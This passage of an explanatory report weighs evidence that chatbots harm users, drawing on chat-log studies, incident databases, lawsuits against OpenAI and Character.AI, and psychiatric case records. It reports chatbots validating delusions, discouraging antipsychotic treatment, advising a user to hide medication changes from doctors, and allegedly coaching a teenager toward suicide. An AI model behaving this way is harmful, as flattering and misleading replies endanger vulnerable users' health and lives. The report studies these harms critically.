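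This is closer to evidence of harm than OpenAI's estimates are, because it includes both the chatbot's contribution and some sign of what the user did next. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since many people would never return to the same conversation to report what happened. That is reasonable, but false alarms could also make the measured rates too high. At a rate of 0.048%, wrongly flagging one conversation in 5,000 would account for about 40% of the flagged conversations.

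The published check on the model's ratings can't settle this. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and that margin allows the model to rate a conversation severe when a person would rate it moderate. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates. Two of the four work at Anthropic and were studying their own company's product, though the team published its instructions to the model so that other companies could run the same analysis.

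### Which conversations carried the most risk

The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and below 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of Claude's use. A chatbot that people used mainly for company could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it answered every question as Claude would.

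Roughly 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as from an acute crisis or abuse. Disempowerment was more common when users were more vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it for daily life or treating it as an authority. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, attachment and deference to authority were most strongly linked to signs that users had actually been misled or had acted against their values.

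These results suggest that vulnerable users are at greater risk, but the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour from the same text. A user who describes being followed by the secret services will look vulnerable, and also gives the chatbot a delusion to confirm. Someone who defers to the chatbot's authority, for example by telling Claude "you know better than me", may be ill, but may also not know how often chatbots are wrong.

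### Rising rates and approving users

The researchers looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models alone probably don't explain it. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

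Users gave these potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They did so less often than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, presumably because they did not know it was false. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would reward some replies that had misled people, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4o in April 2025.

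Anthropic's reward model seems less likely than the company's users to favor disempowering replies. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to invite such replies, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each 32 times, and the reward model chose among the answers. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so training with it would probably neither make such replies much more common nor eliminate them.

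## Incident reports and lawsuits

Chat logs seldom show what happened to a user after the conversation. Incident reports and lawsuits start with an outcome, such as a death, a hospital stay or a lost job, and trace it back to a chatbot. They include some of the most serious cases on record, but most come from people who already blame a chatbot, and courts have tested very few of their claims.

### How incident databases count cases

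Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group news articles about the case into an entry. Incident 1106, on chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions, draws on four articles, three from the technology site Futurism and one from the *New York Times*. An automatic classifier labelled AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional. These labels describe how the articles present a case and do not come from an investigation.

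The OECD's monitor automatically collects and classifies incidents and hazards from news sources in real time. This may explain why it has listed research, such as NewsGuard's audit, as incidents.

Because both collections rely on the press, their counts partly measure what journalists choose to cover. Incident 1106 has four articles about several people, including a man killed by police and others committed to hospital against their will. An older entry about an employee fired by a computer program has 20 articles. Entry dates can also be misleading. Incident 1106 is dated 13 June 2025, but the police shooting happened in April.

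The number of incidents also depends on how editors group them. The AI Incident Database lists a new case as a "variant" of an earlier one, not as a separate incident, when both have the same causes, harms and AI system. Ten more people with similar delusions might therefore add nothing to the total. Yet the database has a separate entry for an autistic user who went to hospital after ChatGPT reportedly validated their theory of faster-than-light travel.

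Press coverage can also prompt more reports, because people who read about one case may recognise their own and contact a journalist or a lawyer. Lawyers also file suits in batches, including seven against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025, about harm that had happened over several months. Cases that no family connects with a chatbot never reach the databases.

Chatbot use before a suicide can also be a coincidence. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, around 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have talked to it in their last days, so using a chatbot before dying is weak evidence that it contributed, and what the chatbot wrote is much more informative.

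### The Human Line Project's 185 accounts

The Human Line Project, the support group that helped recruit people for the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, has collected accounts of harm whether or not the press had reported them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew filled in a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) at King's College London analysed the responses in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. After removing duplicates, empty forms and reports with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners.

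Two clinicians coded each report, and a third settled their disagreements. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). The most common theme, that the AI was conscious, appeared in 47 of those 102. In 50 of the 102 (49.0%), whoever filled in the form said the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

Many of the reported consequences were severe. Of the 185 reports, 56.8% mentioned isolation, 33.0% a relationship breakdown, 21.1% hospital admission and 16.8% job loss. Four relatives or acquaintances reported a death by suicide. About two-thirds of the cases involved ChatGPT, which may simply reflect its popularity.

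Earlier mental illness appeared in 32.4% of the reports, and the clinicians suspected a first illness in 44.9%. When the two kinds of report are separated, these figures look much less reliable as evidence that chatbots mostly harm people with no psychiatric history.

| Reported feature | Users' own accounts (95) | Other people's accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
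| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% counts only those who mentioned one anyway. Among the 95 users who described their own history, the figure was 54.7%. The overall figure of 32.4% combines the two groups, so 54.7% is the better estimate for people who contact this group. Only eight of the 95 users reported an earlier psychotic disorder, so most of the diagnoses were of something else.

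A suspected first illness was also most common in the reports with the least information about psychiatric history. A wife who writes that her husband "changed completely" may not mention his depression ten years earlier, and a clinician reading her account could easily take the illness for his first. The two clinicians agreed on this point in 74% of reports, but their kappa was only 0.35, which implies that they would have agreed on about 60% by chance. The 44.9% figure therefore isn't enough to tell whether chatbots make previously healthy people ill.

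The forms may also explain other differences in the table. The form for relatives and friends had a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from other people, but none about how the chatbot replied. Someone who never saw the chats could hardly report that the chatbot had encouraged harm. People having a delusion are also less likely to recognise it, which may explain why others reported loss of insight much more often. Hospital admission, which a relative is likely to know about, was about equally common in both groups.

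Of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. This timing is consistent with two changes to ChatGPT in April, the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the addition of memory across chats. But the form opened in August 2025, shortly after widespread press coverage, and would have attracted people with recent experiences anyway. Morrin and colleagues note that growing use could also explain the pattern.

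The researchers present the study as an early search for warning signs and say it can't establish how common such harm is or what caused it. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records or chat logs. The head of the Human Line Project co-wrote the paper, and two of the King's researchers have received OpenAI funding for other work.

### The Setzer case against Character.AI

A lawsuit can eventually produce evidence that a web form cannot, including complete chat logs, medical records, internal company documents and testimony under oath. But it begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers choose what to quote. If the defendant asks the court to dismiss the case, the judge decides only whether the law would offer a remedy if the alleged facts were true, so letting the case continue is not a finding that the chatbot harmed anyone.

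Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google in October 2024. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the app had presented itself as a real person and a lover, and that her son's mental health had declined severely soon after he started using it.

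The companies replied that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* that Judge Anne Conway said they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. In her May 2025 ruling, she let Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

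Character.AI also argued that product liability law did not apply because it provided a service. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it. On that reasoning, a family might sue over a missing age check but not over a character's gloomy views. Bloomberg Law's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025) reported that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed.

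*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several suits over harm to teenagers. The court then dismissed the Florida case, so no jury heard it. The settlement left open whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, since defendants may settle to avoid the cost or publicity of a trial as well as because they expect to lose.

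### The Raine case against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Courthouse News, they allege that ChatGPT began as his homework assistant and became his "suicide coach", validating his most harmful thoughts and giving him detailed instructions. They also allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Evidence for this would help the family argue that a safer design was available.

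OpenAI published a blog post on the day of the suit about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal answer that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

Both accounts of the chats could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times over several months and still give dangerous help in between. Moore and colleagues found similarly inconsistent replies in their 19 chat logs. The dispute over causation is harder to resolve because it depends on what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

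### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026, a California judge joined *Raine* and 11 other cases in a coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). Coordination puts one judge in charge of cases from different counties so that lawyers don't have to repeat the same motions and interviews. Coordination is not a ruling on whether the claims are true. OpenAI supported it, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over.

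The original request to consolidate the lawsuits covered eight cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In the other three, the plaintiffs are adults who survived, including Allan Brooks, whom Chandra and colleagues discuss in their paper on delusional spirals. Only two of the eight users were minors, but lawyers choose which cases to take, so the ages can't show which users are at greatest risk.

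All eight complaints blame GPT-4o and date the harm to April 2025 or later. The lawyers' request describes the alleged injuries in nearly identical words and attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to every user, including Adam Raine. Because that phrase is part of a legal argument, it should not be counted as a diagnosis.

The proceeding has since grown. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), an article on a small local site, reported 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December. That count is plausible because lawyers were still filing new cases in October, but the court's February order lists only the first 12.

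The case in the article concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and neither ended them nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, describes him as healthy, with no history of mental illness. If the dates in the complaint are right, his last conversations took place after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The allegations would then concern a newer model, and replacing GPT-4o would not have solved the problem.

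### OpenAI's defences and the open legal questions

OpenAI's main defence in the coordinated cases is that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Courts have typically treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out, so Conway's ruling on Character.AI may not be a reliable guide. The ruling also does not bind California's courts.

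Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families may struggle to identify the defect. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. Engineers can't point to a faulty line of code behind a particular reply. Plaintiffs have therefore concentrated on features that a company chooses, such as memory, a humanlike manner and the lack of an automatic end to dangerous conversations.

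*Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects what chatbots write. If courts agree, most claims in these cases, including those for negligence, will probably fail unless the plaintiff can show unlawful incitement to violence, which is hard to prove.

People who never used the chatbot have also sued. One suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled this way partly because state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, and made no finding of fault.

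Families of people injured or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven more suits that month. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but failed to tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

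### Lawsuits over medical advice

Three suits filed in 2026 allege that false or dangerous medical information caused physical harm. In one, the parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy who died in February, say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication. They accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy* reports that the parents also allege the chatbot advised her to hide the changes from her doctors.

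In another suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT mixed bad medical advice with spiritual guidance and led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The third suit concerns a college student who died of an overdose. His family says he had followed ChatGPT's advice about mixing substances, including an active recommendation on the day of the overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026).

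These are still allegations, and the suits are at an early stage. OpenAI could make the same arguments about services and causation as in the coordinated cases. But if the logs contain the alleged advice, causation may be easier to establish here than in a suicide case. Cutting anti-seizure medication can cause seizures, so the plaintiffs could link a specific reply to a user's decision and then to a physical injury.

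The cases also give reason to doubt that false information mainly harms unsophisticated users. Wan worked in software, but skill with computers does not teach someone how to reduce a medicine safely. Her epilepsy also made an error far more dangerous for her than for most people.

### Suits by state governments

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight October complaints shared lawyers and contained large identical passages. They are therefore better understood as one set of allegations than as eight independent investigations.

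The states mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public, especially parents, by presenting an unsafe product as safe. They say the product encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also object to the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and to its collection of children's data. Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

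A state that sues over deception has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, but it usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. That avoids the hardest question in the families' cases, but a victory would also provide less evidence of how many people ChatGPT had hurt. The argument that ChatGPT is a service would probably help OpenAI less here, because consumer protection laws generally cover services too. The suits have only just begun, and OpenAI can still dispute that its statements were misleading or that parents would have understood them as the states claim.

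### Laws and product changes

The deaths of Setzer and Raine had political effects long before any court ruled on their causes. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that chatbots' memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The following month California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Garcia had campaigned for. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue. New York had already passed a law with similar requirements on suicidal thoughts and disclosure, and it took effect in November 2025.

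Companies also changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and that November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. None of these steps is an admission that a chatbot caused a death. The laws focus on minors and companion chatbots, so their strongest protections don't cover many of the people in the lawsuits. Most of the users in the first eight coordinated cases were adults who used a general-purpose chatbot.

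### How the law treats vulnerable users

Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care against harms it could foresee. The company doesn't have to have known that a particular user was ill, as long as it could foresee that people in a similar state would use its chatbot and might be hurt. OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal users in October 2025, and after that it would have difficulty arguing that such users were unforeseeable. Plaintiffs injured earlier would need other evidence of what the company knew at the time, and they would still have to show that its precautions were inadequate.

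Once a court has found a defendant responsible for an injury, the defendant "takes the victim as found". A careless driver who knocks over a cyclist with brittle bones must pay for the broken hip, even if a healthier cyclist would have had only a bruise. By the same reasoning, a company whose negligence led its chatbot to worsen a user's delusion could not reduce its liability by arguing that most users would have dismissed the reply.

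The rule determines how much of an injury the defendant must pay for. The plaintiff must still prove carelessness and causation, and the defendant does not have to pay for an illness that was already there. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into intense delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he proves that, a court would still have to separate the harm ChatGPT added from the course his illness would have taken anyway.

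Lawsuits over suicides face a further difficulty because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own independent act, so a defendant's carelessness does not count as the legal cause of the death. Courts have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant's conduct produced an uncontrollable impulse or where the defendant had a special duty to protect the person. The families' lawyers must persuade courts either that a chatbot's role in months of intimate conversation qualifies as an exception or that the traditional rule should not apply to a defective product.

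In their strict product liability claim, the Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A plaintiff can therefore meet this test without showing that the user was unusually fragile or unusually robust.

These rules give both sides reasons to describe a user's past selectively. The Habib family's lawyers stress that the user was healthy, which makes it easier to blame the chatbot. OpenAI's answer to the Raines stressed the user's earlier suicidal thoughts, which weakens the link between the chatbot and the harm but may also make the harm look more foreseeable. Statements about mental health in complaints and defences are therefore poor evidence of who is at risk, at least until a court can compare them with medical records from before the person began using the chatbot.

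## Medical records and clinical cases

Clinicians write medical notes for treatment rather than litigation, and the notes may begin years before a patient first used a chatbot. Two teams have searched the records of large psychiatric services for signs of harm. A few psychiatrists have also published detailed accounts of single patients, some after reading the patients' chat logs.

### Two searches of hospital records

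Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Zachary Bergson and colleagues at the center checked the records of 215,712 mental health patients and classed 28 (0.013%) as having "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use.

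An earlier version of their paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes how the team searched records for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded those that were unrelated to AI or whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients. Besides the 28 with AI psychosis, 17 had used chatbots with no apparent effect on their symptoms, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

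In Denmark, a team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched 10.7 million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers, judging independently, agreed that chatbot use might have contributed to the symptoms of 38 of these patients.

| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark Region |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 215,712 | 53,974 |
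| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| Diagnosis required | Psychosis | None in particular |
| What counted as a case | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | Any symptom that chatbot use might have worsened |
| Cases | 28 (0.013%) | 38 (0.070%) |

The Danish rate is about five times as high, but the Danish team counted many more kinds of harm. Delusions accounted for 11 of the 38 cases, or 0.020% of all patients, not far from the Vanderbilt figure. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Mania, depression, anxiety, obsessions or compulsions, and a few other problems each appeared in fewer than five patients. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases.

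The researchers also found 32 patients in the Danish notes who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as to understand their illness or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. They did not establish that any of these patients got better, or that chatbots had made the 38 worse.

### Why the notes miss cases

A chatbot appears in a patient's notes only if someone brings it up and a clinician thinks it is worth recording. Neither service systematically asked patients about chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, points out that even patients who mention a chatbot may not reveal what they told it.

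One Danish patient told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article on chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after that.

"ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis, so the Danish search, which used narrower keywords, probably missed people whose notes named another product or said only "AI". Neither search could find people who never sought treatment.

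Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as calling the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". There probably are more, but the records can't be used to estimate how many. If clinicians noted one relevant case in ten, the true Vanderbilt figure would be 280 patients, or 0.13%. The raters could also have blamed a chatbot for symptoms it had not affected, especially as nobody has clinically validated the Vanderbilt rating system.

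The percentages also depend on who is in the denominator. Most of the 215,712 patients presumably did not have psychosis, and many may never have used a chatbot, so the risk for a patient with psychosis who talks to one every day could be far above 0.013%. Dividing the 28 by the 45 patients with psychosis and recorded chatbot use gives 62%, which is surely too high because clinicians are more likely to mention a chatbot when it seems to be part of the problem. Neither study's rate is comparable to OpenAI's weekly 0.07%, which covers possible symptoms whatever their cause.

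### Whether GPT-4o explains the timing

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. But about 23 of the study's 40.5 months also came after the release, so if cases had been spread evenly over time, the expected number would be

28 × 23 / 40.5 ≈ 16.

Chance alone would turn 16 into 24 or more only about once in 800 tries, so cases probably did become more frequent. That could have happened without any change in the models, because many more people were using chatbots by then. If average use was *k* times as high after the release as before it, and the risk per user stayed the same, the expected number of later cases is

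28 × 23*k* / (23*k* + 17.5).

With *k* = 4 this comes to 23.5, almost exactly what the researchers found. ChatGPT's audience grew several-fold over these years, so a ratio of four is plausible. Clinicians also became more aware of the problem, which Østergaard thinks explains part of the rise in the Danish notes. This awareness would have raised the later Vanderbilt numbers too.

The timing of the cases in the hospital data is compatible with harm from GPT-4o but adds very little evidence for it. The chat logs and the tests on replayed conversations are much better reasons to suspect the model. A fairer check of the hospital data would be whether the 17 patients with neutral chatbot use also appeared mostly after May 2024. If they did, growth in chatbot use would be enough to explain the pattern.

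### First episodes with existing symptoms

Among the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, reports a figure of 17.6% (three of 17) for the neutral users. Yet the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 AI psychosis cases and had been the catalyst for new ones in only three.

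These findings are compatible because a first episode of psychosis usually develops slowly. For weeks or months beforehand, a person may sleep badly, grow suspicious of friends or start to see messages in coincidences. Psychiatrists call this period the prodrome. Someone who confides in a chatbot during it already has symptoms, even if no doctor has ever diagnosed psychosis. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 18 had symptoms that the chatbot had amplified, so at least seven must have been in both groups.

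Psychiatrists don't all use "amplifier" this way. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), John Torous of Harvard Medical School, who helped devise the categories, reserved the term for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Lehrer, in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, describes a broader definition that includes prodromal symptoms. The Vanderbilt ratings make sense only under a similarly broad definition, so the 64% can't be taken as the share of patients who had a known psychotic illness before they used a chatbot.

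Østergaard urges people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful with chatbots. That is sensible advice, but it won't protect someone who is becoming psychotic for the first time and doesn't know it. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that such people are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about the strange things they have started to experience.

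Her explanation is plausible, though not the only one. People in a first episode tend to be young and may use chatbots more. Doctors may also ask a new patient more about recent changes in their life than they would ask someone with a 20-year history of schizophrenia.

### A first psychosis after two nights with ChatGPT

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic or manic. She worked in medicine, had used large language models in her studies and job, and understood well how they worked. After 36 hours on call without proper sleep, she began using GPT-4o. Among more ordinary requests, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

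She spent another sleepless night giving ChatGPT details about her brother and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it assured her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

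A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant she took for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she became delusional again and spent three days in hospital. By then ChatGPT had switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

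Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped form her first delusions. They also list other possible contributors, including depression, the stimulant, lack of sleep and what she called a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. The second episode developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, so she evidently could become psychotic without a flattering chatbot, although the first episode may have made the second more likely.

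### Cases with fewer or more likely causes

The Danish patient whose doctors overlooked ChatGPT had fewer such risk factors. He was in his twenties, had no personal or family history of mental illness, did not use drugs, and generally slept about eight hours a night. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks until he gave it about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed this belief and urged him to keep his ideas from people who did not understand him. He developed severe mania, recovered, and was working full-time seven months after leaving hospital.

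He is certain that his mania would never have happened without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. Of these cases, his provides the strongest evidence that a chatbot played a causal role. Still, he was under strain from his thesis and serious illness in his family, and mania can first appear at his age in people with no known risk factors.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe another case, a man in his thirties, also with no psychiatric history, who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. They think the drugs were a more likely cause than the chatbot. But ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He refused it in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice. A chatbot can therefore do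 harm by keeping a patient from treatment, even if it did not cause the illness.

False information can also lead to psychosis through poisoning. Pierre and colleagues cite a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, a toxic compound, at a chatbot's suggestion.

### Cause, trigger or content

Psychiatrists disagree about what would have happened to such patients without a chatbot. Some patients might never have become ill. Others might have had the same episode later, or a milder one at the same time. For others, the chatbot may have supplied only the subject of the delusion.

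People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, such as believing that the radio or television was speaking to them. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it fit this pattern. Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness.

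Torous thinks chatbots differ from television because they answer back and can validate a delusion for weeks. But after reading the news reports, he expected a wave of patients that never came. He is comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely cause psychosis in people with no history of it. His observation is evidence against a large effect but not a small one. At a clinic that normally sees 100 first episodes of psychosis a year, the number can vary by about ten through chance, so nobody there would notice five extra cases.

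Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and one of the doctors who reported the case of the 26-year-old woman, suggests that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares it to the many showers a patient with bipolar disorder takes as mania sets in, which are an early sign of the mania and not its cause. He thinks a chatbot might worsen an episode or bring it on sooner, but is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability.

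In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, Taylor, who chairs its psychiatry department, says that psychosis often follows a triggering event, such as a bereavement or the first use of a strong drug, in someone already vulnerable. An intense relationship with a chatbot might be such a trigger. This is worrying because many vulnerable people would never learn of their vulnerability without a trigger. Østergaard stresses the danger more than Sarma or Torous do, though he too says that a causal link is difficult to prove.

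### The comparison that could settle it

Everyone in the Vanderbilt and Danish studies was already a patient. To find out whether chatbots contribute to psychosis, researchers also need people who were just as vulnerable but stayed well. They could match each new patient with such a person of the same age, with similar family history, sleep, drug use and early symptoms, and compare the two people's dated chat logs from before the patient's illness began. If long conversations that affirm strange ideas were no more common among the patients, the argument that chatbots contribute to psychosis would be much weaker.

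Sarma is leading a study that could supply half the data for this comparison. His team is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, which it will match with clinical information. The results may show whether heavy use comes before or after the first symptoms, but the study leaves out people who stayed well.

An experiment would be more convincing. Doctors could take people at high risk of psychosis and randomly offer half of them help in cutting down on chatbot use. If chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, the group offered help should have fewer cases, even after years of follow-up. If chatbots only make psychosis start earlier, the two groups should eventually have similar numbers of cases. If chatbots only affect what delusions are about, the groups should differ only in the content of their delusions.

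A trial of whether cutting down on chatbot use prevents psychosis would need far more people than one clinic could recruit. Suppose that 10% of high-risk people become psychotic within a year and that cutting down lowers this to 8%. Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

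## Studies that compare kinds of user

To test directly who gets hurt, researchers would follow many kinds of chatbot user for years and count the injuries in each group. Existing studies each cover part of this: some test whether chatbots give certain people worse answers, and others measure who believes a wrong answer. Court records show who acted on a chatbot's mistake and what harm they suffered as a result. These questions need separate answers because a group can do well on one and badly on another. A lawyer may be harder to fool about the law than a client, but may ask a chatbot about it far more often.

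### Worse answers for less educated users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions built around common misconceptions, all multiple-choice. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the person's education, command of English and country of origin, and included a control version with no biography.

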